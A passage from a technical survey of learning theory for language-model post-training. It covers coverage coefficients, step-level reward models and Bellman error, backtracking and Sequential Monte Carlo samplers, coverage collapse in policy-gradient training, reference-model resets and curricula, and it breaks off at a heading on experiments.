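For example, suppose a response is a string of 30 bits, and the base model writes 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 after every prefix. One hidden string earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. At β = 0.03, the best policy writes the hidden string with probability 0.999996. The base model writes it with probability 2⁻³⁰, so C_cov is almost exactly 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. But no policy can more than double the probability of a bit that has probability 1/2 under the base model, so C_cond is at most 2.

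C_cond is usually smaller than C_cov, but not always. Suppose the first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, every completion earns a reward of 1, and after a 0, only one in a million does. At β = 0.05, C_cov is about 2 while C_cond is about 998,000. C_cond is so large because its definition covers every prefix, including the opening 0, which the best policy writes only about once in a million responses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states that C_cond never exceeds C_cov, but it does in this example.

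### Why good token-level coverage is not enough

In the 30-bit problem, suppose the judge scores only complete strings. Each string from the base model is the hidden one with probability 2⁻³⁰, so finding it by sampling takes about a billion draws on average. Going back to earlier prefixes doesn't help, because the base model gives 0 and 1 equal probability after every prefix and its samples contain no information about the hidden string. A learner that submits strings in order without repeats still needs about 540 million submissions on average.

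Now suppose a checker reports after each bit whether the prefix still matches the hidden string. The learner draws a bit, keeps it if it is right and draws again if it is wrong. This takes two draws per bit on average, or 60 for the whole string.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* studies checkers that decide whether a prefix can still lead to a valid response. It shows that access to such a checker can make an intractable generation problem tractable, even in very simple settings. The methods it analyses include tokenwise rejection sampling, the procedure just described.

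When rewards aren't simply right or wrong, the value of a prefix can take the place of the checker's verdict. V(prefix) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of that prefix. The best policy then follows the rule

π*(next step | prefix) ∝ π_ref(next step | prefix) · V(prefix plus that step).

With exact values of V, a learner can sample from the best policy one step at a time, using about C_cond draws per step. But V averages over exponentially many completions, so a learner can rarely calculate it exactly and has to learn it during exploration or use a reward model that approximates it.

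### MultiTurnSpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues take the first approach with MultiTurnSpannerSampling, a step-by-step version of their whole-response algorithm. The learner can request a next step from the base model after any prefix and receives the features of the extended prefix. The judge still scores only complete responses.

The algorithm learns a separate list of weights θ_h for each step h, and its policies have the form

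π_θ(next step | prefix) ∝ π_ref(next step | prefix) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(prefix plus that step)⟩/β).

Unlike the whole-response formula, this one normalises the probabilities at every step, as a real language model does.

Foster and colleagues combine three ideas in the algorithm:

- **Working backwards.** The learner fits the last step first, then the one before it, and so on. When it reaches step h, it already has policies for the later steps and can use them to complete a response after any choice at step h.
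- **Returning to chosen prefixes.** To compare two possible next steps, the learner needs to try both from the same prefix. With a language model, it can do this by feeding the prompt and prefix back in.
- **Keeping informative prefixes.** For each step, the learner builds a small set of prefixes whose features cover the directions it needs for estimating θ_h. This set has the same role as the spanner in the whole-response algorithm.

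Theorem 5.1 guarantees a policy whose KL-regularised reward is within ε of the best. The number of reward queries is polynomial in d, H, 1/ε, the length limit B on each θ_h and the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. The number of sampling calls is polynomial in C_cond and the number of reward queries. Neither bound includes C_cov. The number of possible next steps is also absent from both bounds, so a step can be a whole lemma.

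These polynomials are much worse than the ones for whole-response SpannerSampling, and Foster and colleagues present the theorem as a proof of concept. They derive it from a more general result for reinforcement learning problems where the learner doesn't know how its actions change the state but can return to states it has already visited. Earlier work on similar problems with linear values found that such returns make learning tractable when the best action beats the others by a clear margin, and that learning can be intractable without them even when that margin exists. In the new result, the KL penalty replaces the margin.

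### Linear rewards do not give a linear policy at each step

The key assumption in Theorem 5.1 is that the best policy π* is a step-by-step linear softmax policy. In terms of values, this means β log V must be linear in the features φ_h when the learner compares two next steps after the same prefix.

A linear reward doesn't guarantee this. Proposition H.1 shows that a reward can be a sum of linear terms, one per step, even when no step-by-step linear softmax policy equals π*. In the 30-bit problem, for example, let every feature at steps 1 to 29 be zero, and let the feature at step 30 be 1 for the hidden string and 0 for all others. The reward is then linear, with a weight of 1 at the last step. But both choices for the first bit have identical features, so every policy in the class gives each probability 1/2, while π* gives the correct one probability 0.999998.

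The value of the first bit depends on a reward 29 steps later through the logarithm of an average of exponentials. This operation doesn't preserve linearity, so the value may not be linear even when the reward is. SpannerSampling still works here because it only requires a linear reward, but the number of samples it draws grows with C_cov.

If the feature at every step is instead 1 for a prefix that matches the hidden string and 0 for any other, the assumption holds, with correct weights that rise from about 0.40 at the first step to 1 at the last. But the learner can now tell from the features after each bit whether the prefix is right, as it could with the checker. Any features that satisfy the assumption must contain such a signal, because the two next bits differ in value after a right prefix and have equal value after a wrong one. So Theorem 5.1 doesn't contradict the result that blind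 search, which lacks this signal, needs a billion draws.

### Lower bounds for search with a reward model

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* considers a learner that can sample next steps from the base model and use a reward model to score any prefix. The learner may output a response only if it has requested samples at every point along it, which rules out lucky guesses.

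The target distribution is the base model's probabilities multiplied by the final score and rescaled to sum to 1. It equals π* if the final score is exp(r/β). The learner must come within 1/3 of the target in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The paper's first lower bound assumes only that a prefix's score changes by a factor of at most L when the response grows by one step. In the hard problems, each step has L equally likely options, and only one opening of 2H/3 steps is right. Every prefix has a score of 1 until the opening is complete, so the scores up to that point don't reveal which opening is right. In each of the remaining H/3 steps, the score is multiplied by L if the opening was right and divided by L otherwise. Responses with the right opening end up with slightly more than half of the target probability.

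A learner within 1/3 of the target must therefore produce the right opening with probability above 1/6, which means trying at least L^(2H/3)/6 openings. With L = 2 and H = 30, that is about 175,000.

The reward model in these problems fails because its early scores don't reflect what comes later. The Bellman error, which is zero for exact values, measures this mismatch. A reward model has Bellman error at most b if, for every prefix, its score is within a factor of 1 + b of the average score after the base model takes one more step.

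With this extra condition, the paper's lower bound becomes a constant times (1 + b)^(2H/3). The proof as written gives each step 1 + b options, which makes sense only when b is a whole number. For b below 1, one can repair the proof by using two-way choices in the first few steps, with about (1 + b)^(2H/3) openings in total, and letting the error build up over the remaining steps.

| Bellman error b | (1 + b)^(2H/3) for H = 30 | For H = 300 |
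|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 190 million |
| 1/H | 1.93 | 1.95 |

When b shrinks in proportion to 1/H, the exponential growth disappears. The same condition appears in the paper's upper bounds.

### Upper bounds when the Bellman error is small

The simplest guided method builds a single response, choosing each next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the score. The paper proves that the resulting distribution is within 2Hb of the target in total variation. For H = 30 and b = 0.001, this bound is 0.06. Once b reaches 1/60, the bound is at least 1, the maximum total variation distance, so it guarantees nothing, although this doesn't prove that the method fails.

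Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, reduces the error by working on many partial responses at once. At each step it extends every one of them with the base model, compares their scores before and after, and then copies the promising ones and drops the others. To reach a given total-variation error under the paper's assumptions, it is enough to keep

L⁶ · H · (1 + b)^(6(H−1)) / (2 · error)

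partial responses. With L = 2, H = 30, b = 0.01 and an error of 0.1, that is about 54,000 partial responses and 1.6 million sampling calls. At b = 1/30 the requirement rises to 2.9 million partial responses, so "order 1/H" still leaves a large constant.

A third method generates complete responses with the simple guided method and corrects for its bias. It keeps one response and repeatedly proposes a replacement, which it accepts with a probability based on how much the guided method over- or under-produces each of the two. Each round reduces the error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The correction requires about H² draws at every step, and the total number of draws is of order L · H³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

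These guarantees don't cover the 30-bit problem, because the limit L applies to decreases in the score as well as increases. With exact values at β = 0.03, a wrong last bit reduces the score by a factor of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, so L must be at least that large. The same difficulty arises in tasks where one mistake ruins the response, as it does in many proofs.

### How small errors accumulate

Rohatgi and colleagues instead measure a reward model's quality by whether its score for each prefix is within a factor c of the prefix's true value V. Even when c is close to 1, the simple guided method can drift away from the target.

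In the first example, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response is valid if it contains no c. The reward model is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1.1. As a result, the guided method writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 10,000 steps it writes about 5,240 a's on average instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50, so the two distributions barely overlap. In general, the distance between the distributions grows with the error times √H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a constant.

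Every response in this example is valid, so the error matters only when the goal is to match the right distribution. A second example shows a loss of reward. Each response is a string of bits whose reward is the share of 1s, β is 1/H, and the base model produces 0s and 1s equally often. The reward model gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix one bit shorter. These scores are always within a factor of 2 of the correct values, but they are the same for both choices of the next bit, so the guided method reproduces the base model. The resulting KL-regularised reward is 0.5, compared with 0.62 for the best policy.

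Errors don't accumulate this way if the scores are exact values for some other reward, and so have zero Bellman error with respect to it. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why reward models that define their scores implicitly, through a policy's probabilities, seem to guide generation better than models trained to predict scores directly.

### Backtracking

The delayed scores in the second example arrive too late to help choose a bit, but they can show whether the previous bit was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use this kind of information in an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes deletes the most recent step.

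VGB treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty response at the root and complete responses at the leaves. Starting from the root, it repeats the following move:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix. (The mathematical analysis needs this pause.)
2. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to its base probability times the score of the extended prefix, and give deletion a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
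3. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

With delayed scores, whenever VGB moves in the middle of a response, it deletes the last bit about 65% of the time if that bit was 0 and 41% of the time if it was 1, so it tends to keep the better bits.

The weights also make the final distribution correct. Each link between a prefix and its extension has a weight equal to the base probability of the extended prefix times its score. From its current position, VGB moves forward or backward along a link with probability proportional to that link's weight. In the long run, the walk visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its base probability times its final score, as the target distribution requires. Errors in the scores of unfinished responses change how long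 the walk takes, but not how often it visits one complete response relative to another in the long run.

This argument needs exact final scores. If every other score is within a factor c of the true value, VGB comes close to its long-run behaviour after about H² · c⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each run then ends at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8cH), and the learner repeats the run if it doesn't. For H = 30 and c = 2, this takes up to 480 runs on average, each of 14,400 moves, or about 7 million moves in total, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When there are too many possible next steps to list, each move also takes about C_cond draws.

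Backtracking is slower than necessary when the scores are exact. It is then as likely to delete a step as to add one, so the length of the response goes up and down at random. In the 30-bit problem, VGB takes about 900 moves to reach a complete string, or 1,800 if pauses are counted, whereas the checker-based method needs 60 draws.

### Two measures of reward-model error

VGB tolerates constant-factor errors at any length. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound for a constant Bellman error, because a Bellman error of b at each step can compound to a factor of (1 + b)^H by the end. In the hard problems above with L = 2 and H = 30, the reward model gives the right opening a score of 1 when its true value is 1,024. The condition for VGB excludes errors that large.

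VGB runs in polynomial time when every score is within a factor of 2 of the true value, even though the Bellman error can then be as large as 3. A Bellman error of order 1/H is sufficient for efficient search, but a particular reward model may work well with a larger one. The lower bound applies to methods that must succeed for every reward model with a given Bellman error.

The next table compares the assumptions behind the main algorithms. Costs leave out constants and logarithms.

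| Result | Source of guidance | Main assumption | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTurnSpannerSampling, from Foster and colleagues | Features of prefixes and scores of complete responses | π* is a step-by-step linear softmax policy | Polynomial in C_cond, d, H, B and 1/ε |
| Corrected guided sampling, from *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* | A reward model for prefixes and exact final scores | Bellman error of order 1/H, and scores that change by a factor of at most L per step | L · H³ |
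| VGB, from Rohatgi and colleagues | A reward model for prefixes and exact final scores | Every score is within a factor c of the true value | C_cond · c⁵ · H³ |

Only the first algorithm learns the reward as it runs. The other two assume that someone has already trained a reward model, and their costs don't include that training.

### Errors that are small only on average

A trained reward model is unlikely to be accurate for every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse VGB when the ratio of score to value, and its inverse, are at most c on average over prefixes written by π*. They don't require exact final scores here. The number of moves grows with H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. For any small δ, VGB produces each response at least δ/(48Hc²) times as often as π* does, except for a set of responses that π* writes with total probability at most δ. A learner can then draw several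 responses from VGB and choose the best.

The average has to be over responses from π*. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a similar bound on the average error under the base model isn't enough for any efficient algorithm, and neither is a bound on the absolute error in the values.

Other experiments used VGB with trained reward models. In the three-letter problem, its output was closer to the target than that of the simple guided method, and the advantage grew with H. In another experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70, while the two methods were about equal on the types of data in the test cases. These gains mostly required more computation. The experiments also stopped the walk at the first complete response, a shortcut that can bias the results and isn't covered by the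 theorems.

### Parallel search with weaker assumptions

VGB has to make its moves one after another. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, return to Sequential Monte Carlo, which can extend all its partial responses in parallel, and prove a guarantee that needs only average accuracy. With N partial responses, the total-variation error is at most

√(H² · C_cond · (1 + χ²) / N),

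where χ² measures the average squared relative error in the distributions that the scores define over prefixes. Unlike L, C_cond limits only rises in value, so this bound does cover the 30-bit problem. With exact scores, 180,000 partial responses are enough for an error of 0.1. That is 5.4 million sampling calls, far below the 32 billion for blind search but also far above 60.

Part of this gap is real, since Golowich and colleagues prove that ordinary Sequential Monte Carlo can need on the order of √H partial responses even with exact scores. This happens because the selection step makes partial responses compete with each other. Their modified version accepts or rejects each extension separately, so it needs only one partial response when scores are exact.

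They also prove a lower bound for methods that never use later scores to revise earlier choices. Even when every score is within a constant factor of the true value and C_cond is 2, such methods need more than log H/(4 log log H) partial responses. This bound is only about 1.3 at a million steps, so its main value is in showing that some growth with H is unavoidable for these methods. The upper bounds grow much faster, and the best possible rate is unknown.

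Tests on mathematics problems suggest that these theorems may address the wrong goal for finding correct answers. Golowich and colleagues used a small Qwen2.5 model with a separate reward model trained to judge mathematical steps. On most problems in the MATH500 benchmark, Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 partial responses did at least as well as choosing the best of 32 independent responses. But larger χ² error often went with higher accuracy when they varied how sharply the reward model separated good prefixes from bad ones on ten problems.

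Their explanation is that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also discard some correct ones. Losing correct ones hurts a learner that has to reproduce the whole target distribution, but a learner that needs only one correct answer can succeed without the others.

### Where step-level scores come from

A common way to train a reward model for prefixes is to have the base model complete many of them and fit the scores to the final rewards. This works when completions succeed reasonably often. In the 30-bit problem, a learner that starts from the empty string needs about a billion completions to get one success, the same as blind search. Until then, a reward model that scores every prefix zero fits the data perfectly. Such a model provides no guidance, even though its average squared error in predicting the final reward is only about one in a billion over all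 possible strings.

Training needs far fewer samples when it starts from a correct prefix. Given the first 20 correct bits, the base model completes the string correctly once in 1,024 attempts on average, and given the first 25, once in 32. A learner with a correct solution can therefore train the scores for late steps first and work backwards. Without one, it has to find correct prefixes some other way, for example from easier versions of the task.

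## Theory of policy-gradient training and curricula

Few developers run anything like SpannerSampling. Most train with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, which adjust the model's weights to make well-scored responses more likely. These methods also need many samples to find a rare good response, and some of them can increase that number as they run. The number falls sharply if a judge can check unfinished responses, or if the task splits into stages that the model can learn one at a time.

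### What a training step learns from

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples a response y to a prompt x from the current policy, gets its reward r and changes the weights θ by α · r · ∇log π_θ(y|x), where α is the learning rate. The gradient is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest, so a response with a high reward becomes more likely. Responses that are never sampled or that get zero reward contribute nothing to the update. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a batch contains no correct response, the weights therefore don't change. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, but that average is also zero in this case, so the weights still don't change.

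For example, suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of a good response, whose probability p starts at 10⁻⁶. With α = 1, each success raises the log-odds by about 1 and makes the good response about 2.7 times as likely. The first success takes a million draws on average, the second about 370,000 and the third about 135,000. The good response becomes common after about 1.6 million draws, nearly two thirds of which come before the first success. Training is also slow when the exact average update replaces the sampled one. The exact gradient is p(1 − p), which starts at about one in a million, so p needs about a million steps to reach one half.

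### One correct response per prompt

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* analyses policy-gradient training for a simplified language model. A response has H tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. The probability of each next token is proportional to exp(⟨w, φ⟩), where φ is a vector of features of the prompt, the text so far and the candidate token, and w is a weight vector shared across all steps. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. There is no KL penalty. The goal is to give the correct response a probability of at least 1 − ε on average over prompts.

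The features must also separate correct from incorrect tokens by a margin γ. This means that for some unit vector w, the correct next token scores at least γ higher than every other token, provided the text so far is correct.

The base model's probability of giving the correct response varies between prompts, and the paper summarises it with the likelihood quantile. At level ε, this is the largest probability that the base model reaches on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose the base model gives the correct response with probability 0.1 on 90% of prompts and 10⁻⁹ on the rest. The quantile is then 0.1 at ε = 0.2 and 10⁻⁹ at ε = 0.05. A learner that tolerates errors on 20% of prompts can ignore the hard ones, but one that tolerates only 5% must get some of them right. The coverage coefficient is the same in both cases because it depends on the worst prompt, whatever the target error.

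In the paper's most efficient method, the learner first tries a response from its current policy. If that fails, it draws from an equal mixture of the base model and random text until a response is correct or it reaches a limit of about 1/q draws, where q is the quantile at roughly the target error. It then takes a gradient step on the correct response. Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs 1/(γ²ε) prompts and

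(1/q + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries. Over the whole of training, the current policy makes about 1/γ² mistakes, and each mistake leads to at most about 1/q further draws. With γ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.001, that is 10,000 mistakes and ten million extra draws, plus one first attempt on each of 100,000 prompts. A learner that may submit only one response per prompt needs about a hundred million queries by the paper's bound.

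The proof is fairly simple because the learner updates only on correct responses. Training then amounts to raising the log-probability of the right answer, which is a concave function of w and so has no local maxima below the global one. These figures assume a learning rate that shrinks when the gradient is large. With a fixed rate, the paper's bound is larger by a factor of H.

### The lower bound on reward queries

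No learner can do much better in the worst case. For any q between k^(−H) and 1/2 and any margin γ below 1/H, the paper constructs a base model and features for which every learner needs at least about 1/(qγ²) reward queries on some problem, ignoring logarithms. In the example, this lower bound is ten million queries, which matches the upper bound for responses shorter than 100 tokens.

This theorem counts reward queries, whereas Theorem 2.1 of Foster and colleagues counts sampling calls. Here the learner can consult the base model without adding to the count, and it can submit any response, even one it has never drawn. In the method just described, the two counts are equal because the learner submits everything it draws. More generally, a learner that submits only responses it has drawn, each at most once, makes at least as many sampling calls as reward queries, so the lower bound on reward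 queries also applies to its sampling calls. A lower bound on sampling calls does not imply a comparable bound on reward queries.

The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees for XPO and SpannerSampling, which rely on linear features of complete responses. In the theorem's setting, a score of 0 eliminates only one of k^H candidates, and the margin doesn't help because it restricts the features only after a correct opening.

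More pretraining raises the quantile, but perhaps not at the error level the learner needs to reach. Pretraining on n labelled examples can reduce the base model's error to about 1/(γ²n), or 0.01 for a million examples with γ = 0.01. The paper proves that, on some distributions of prompts, any pretraining method with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) examples leaves the quantile at ε no higher than k^(−H), the level of random text. With k = 32 and H = 50, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 through rewards for complete responses could then take more than 10⁷⁵ queries. The paper calls this the base model barrier. It constructs the hard cases for pretraining and for reward learning separately, so the barrier limits general guarantees and doesn't prove that a particular model can't improve.

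The paper also compares Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. For small ε, the estimated quantile is zero for both models. However, each estimate uses only 64 responses per problem, too few to distinguish a success probability of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁹.

### Rewards at every token

Exploration no longer needs exponentially many samples if the judge can check each prefix. When the current policy fails, the learner builds the correct response by tokenwise rejection sampling and trains on it.

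The base model now only needs a reasonable chance of writing the correct next token after a correct prefix. The paper takes the lowest such probability within each response and defines a token-level quantile q_tok from it. The number of reward queries becomes about

H · min(1/q_tok, k) / γ² + 1/(γ²ε).

Even random text has q_tok = 1/k. With k = 32, H = 50, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 26 million queries, which a computer could process.

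In a synthetic experiment with 128 tokens per response, the prompts formed 32 clusters, and the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² in four of them. Training with rewards for complete responses used about 4.1 million draws without raising the success rate on these four clusters, whereas training with rewards at every token raised it. Both the experiment and the theorem rely on a perfectly accurate judge of prefixes, and the paper leaves open how to learn one efficiently.

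### Coverage collapse

These methods keep the base model as a fallback, whereas ordinary policy-gradient training samples only from the policy it is changing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that such a policy can almost stop giving a good response that the base model gave often, which they call coverage collapse.

Coverage is measured by the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the model generates an optimal response, meaning one with the highest reward for its prompt. For the base model, this average is C_base, the expected number of draws until an optimal response appears. Smaller values mean better coverage.

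A problem with three responses shows how coverage can get worse while reward improves. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the initial probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each response has its own score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. An exact gradient step changes each score by the learning rate times the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average, 0.82. With a learning rate of 1, the best response's score rises by 0.018 and the second-best's by 0.064. The second-best response gains more because it is eight times as likely. The average reward increases to 0.831, but the probability of the best response falls from 0.100 to 0.097. This decline is small and reverses once the worthless response has almost disappeared.

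For any target error ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a single-prompt problem with C_base at most 6 in which REINFORCE makes optimal responses much rarer before it converges. Its coverage reaches exp(c/√ε), where c is roughly constant, before it settles within ε of the best reward. If c were 1, the chance of an optimal response would fall from at least one in six to about one in 22,000 at ε = 0.01, and to one in 485 million at ε = 0.0025. The number of training steps is at least of order 1/(α√ε) times this coverage. Drawing 26 responses from the base model and keeping the best would find an optimal one with 99% probability.

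The proof uses exact gradients, so larger batches don't solve the problem. A KL penalty for departing from the base model doesn't solve it either, because coming within ε of the best reward requires a penalty coefficient β at most of order ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until coverage has collapsed.

This failure requires partial credit. With a single prompt and rewards of only 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so a step that raises the reward also improves coverage. The theorem is therefore more relevant to graded rewards than to a proof checker that only accepts or rejects, although training on many prompts at once could still reduce coverage on some of them.

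### Resetting the reference model

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to keep a strong KL penalty but change the policy it refers to. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the learner makes its current policy the new reference, and then it maximises reward minus β times the divergence from that reference. If it solves every round exactly, it multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. After t rounds the policy is

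π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(t · r(x,y)/β).

This is also the optimum of a single problem with the original base model and the weaker penalty β/t, but with repeated resets, each round requires only a small change. With β = 1 and rewards of 0 and 1, a round multiplies the odds of a good response over a bad one by at most e. A good response that starts with probability 10⁻⁶ passes one half after 14 rounds.

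The rate of progress follows from comparing π_t with the base model conditioned on giving an optimal response. This comparison policy earns the full reward, and its divergence from the base model is log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of an optimal response. Since π_t does at least as well when divergence is penalized with weight β/t, its reward is at most (β/t) · log(1/p) below the full reward. Averaged over prompts, this gap is at most (β/t) · log C_base, so the number of rounds needed depends on coverage only through its logarithm.

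In practice, each round gives only an approximate solution, and poor coverage makes small errors dangerous. A policy that loses an event of probability 10⁻⁶ may differ from its target by a KL divergence of only about 10⁻⁶. The theorem therefore requires the divergence in each of T rounds to be at most

1 / (64 · C_base · T² · log(eT)).

For C_base = 10⁶, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs 146 rounds and a divergence of at most about 10⁻¹³ in each. The final reward is then within ε of the best, and on at least 80% of prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does.

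### How the cost depends on C_base

Huang and colleagues apply the theorem to simplified versions of several training methods. Their version of PPO takes many gradient steps on one batch, weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and then resets the reference. A method based on the training of the Kimi language models instead uses least squares to fit the logarithm of that ratio to the reward minus the average reward. REBEL also uses least squares but fits differences between pairs of responses. This is similar to OnlineDPO, except that REBEL's reference is the latest policy.

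The guarantees assume linear softmax policies and linear rewards. The next table gives the number of samples for C_base = 1,000, d = 10 features and ε = 0.1. It sets the scale of the features and weights to 1 and omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Samples | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with resets, without clipping | C_base · d/ε³ | 10⁷ |
| Kimi-style method | C_base^(5/4) · d/ε^(7/2) | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
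| REBEL with both responses from the latest policy | C_base/ε³ | 10⁶ |

The Kimi-style method has the largest bound because subtracting the average reward biases the fit, and the stronger penalty that controls this bias requires more rounds. Clipping, PPO's limit on the probability ratios, doesn't change the order of the bound for linear policies. For more general policies, it keeps a few very large ratios from dominating a batch.

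Every sample in the table also needs a score, so the number of reward queries grows with C_base. These methods therefore avoid the hardness result for proper exploration, which applies only when reward queries don't grow with coverage. The total number of samples is far below the 10¹³ in the SpannerSampling example with the same d, ε and coverage value. The comparison is rough because the two theories use different goals and definitions of coverage, but it suggests that a learner shouldn't copy SpannerSampling's long search for a few informative pairs when scores are easy to obtain.

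Resets stop training from losing what the base model can already do, but they don't make a rare response easier to find. All three bounds still contain at least one factor of C_base. If it takes a billion draws from the base model to get an optimal response, the first round of training also needs a billion draws.

Some training methods already reset the reference, including ProRL and those used for the DeepSeek models. Others use no KL penalty, or take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which may be too few to solve a round accurately. The theory treats each response as a single unit with fixed features, so it is uncertain how well its settings carry over to a transformer.

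### Turning a product of waiting times into a sum

A curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty, can improve coverage itself. Suppose a model must get three stages right to solve a task, and it gets each stage right with probability 10⁻² once the previous ones are right. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, so the first success takes a million attempts on average.

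Suppose the learner can check the result of each stage and continue from a correct one. It draws first stages until one passes, then second stages from that point, and then third stages. This takes 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 stage draws on average, about as much text as 100 complete attempts if the stages have equal length. A limit of 408 draws per stage, or 1,224 in total, is enough for a 95% chance of success, compared with three million complete attempts.

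If the learner must start every attempt from the beginning, it can still benefit by training on each stage before moving to the next. The waiting times then depend on how well it has learned the earlier stages:

| Success rate on each earlier stage after training | Wait for stage 1 | Wait for stage 2 | Wait for stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 111 | 123 | 334 |
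| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,100 |
| 0.01 (no improvement) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,100 |

These figures count the draws needed for a single success. If learning a stage takes 1,000 correct examples, the figure in the first row rises to 300,000 draws, while collecting 1,000 complete solutions directly takes a billion.

The saving requires that someone know where to divide the task and that the model have a reasonable chance of succeeding at each stage. A correct result must contain everything the next stage needs, and what the model learns on a stage must carry over to complete attempts. The check must also reject nearly all useless results. Suppose that, at each of the first two stages, nine useless results pass for every useful one. Then only about one in a hundred candidates that pass both checks is worth continuing. The learner has to bring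 about 100 candidates into the last stage and try each about 100 times, which raises the total to roughly 10,000 draws.

Mathematical proofs meet some of these conditions. Lean can check a lemma, and the rest of the proof then needs only the lemma's statement. But Lean accepts any lemma with a valid proof, including useless ones, so a learner without a good plan may still face a long search.

### Curricula for repeated computations

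Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove that a learner can build such a curriculum itself when the task has the right structure. In their problems, a machine updates its state each time it reads an input symbol, for example by keeping a running total modulo 7. The model must predict the state after H steps, and its written reasoning is the list of intermediate states.

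Every step applies the same update rule, which depends only on the current state and the next symbol. Any block of B steps from a long problem is therefore a valid short problem. The verifier accepts or rejects a guess for the state at any point, including the end of a block.

The reference model only needs to be able to solve single blocks. From every starting state, it must give the correct final state of a block with probability at least 1/C_ans, and the correct list of all the block's states with probability at least 1/C_seq. C_ans can be smaller than C_seq because a model may reach the right final state through wrong steps. If the model solves each of K = H/B blocks independently, its probability of solving a complete problem shrinks exponentially in K.

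The algorithm first finds the state at the end of each block by guess-and-check. It draws about C_ans attempts at the first block, uses the verifier to pick a correct final state, and starts the second block from that state. It then trains a model on the blocks and applies the model K times in a row to solve the full problem.

Errors accumulate in this last step. If the model fails on an average of 5% of blocks, the chance of an error somewhere in 20 blocks could be as high as 100%. The algorithm therefore uses boosting, which trains several models in turn, each concentrating on blocks that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote. Ignoring logarithms, the number of verifier queries is

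d/ε + K · d · C_ans + d · C_seq,

where d measures how many examples it takes to learn an update rule from the class. For three blocks with C_ans = C_seq = 100, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 4,100. The simplest method for training on complete problems has a bound of d/ε times a million, or 10⁸, and an earlier method that chooses its training problems adaptively still has a term of 10⁷. The number of blocks multiplies the waiting time in the new bound instead of appearing as an exponent, as in the three-stage example.

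Rajaraman and colleagues assume a restrictive structure. A state can be a whole block of text, so the model can have a fixed window of memory, but the theorem doesn't cover a transformer that uses its entire history. The update must also be deterministic.

### Drawing the right practice problems

Boosting requires blocks that the earlier models got wrong, in the right proportions. Lemma E.6 gives a limit on how efficiently a learner can obtain these blocks. Each draw in the lemma is a long practice problem containing K blocks, not a response from the language model.

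In the hard case, with small probability p, all K blocks of a long problem belong to an unknown type z, which is one of K possibilities. Otherwise, one block belongs to a different, familiar type that the models also get wrong, and the models have already mastered the other blocks. Problems with type z are rare, but each contains K blocks that need practice rather than one, so type z should make up about Kp/(Kp + 1) of the practice set. At p = 3/K this is 75%, although only three in every K long problems contain type z.

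By the lemma, a learner that draws fewer than about √K long problems can miss the correct distribution by at least 1/2 in total variation. A simple count gives a stronger bound for the same construction. In n draws, the learner sees type z with probability at most 3n/K. If it hasn't seen z, it guesses z with probability at most 1/K on average. With n = K/15, it picks z at most about 20% of the time instead of 75%, so the number of long problems must grow in proportion to K.

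This rules out a curriculum that reproduces the ideal practice distribution from only a few long problems. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this limit by changing the target. Their algorithm tests all K blocks of each long problem and picks one at random from those that qualify. The algorithm may in effect neglect a small fraction of long problems, such as the rare kind in the hard case, and the researchers count these as possible errors in their analysis. The number of long problems then stays near d/ε.

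The lemma does not bound the number of responses the language model must generate. For such a bound, Rajaraman and colleagues refer to Foster and colleagues, and they note that for problems without structure, every algorithm needs a number of responses exponential in the number of blocks.

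## Experiments on real language models
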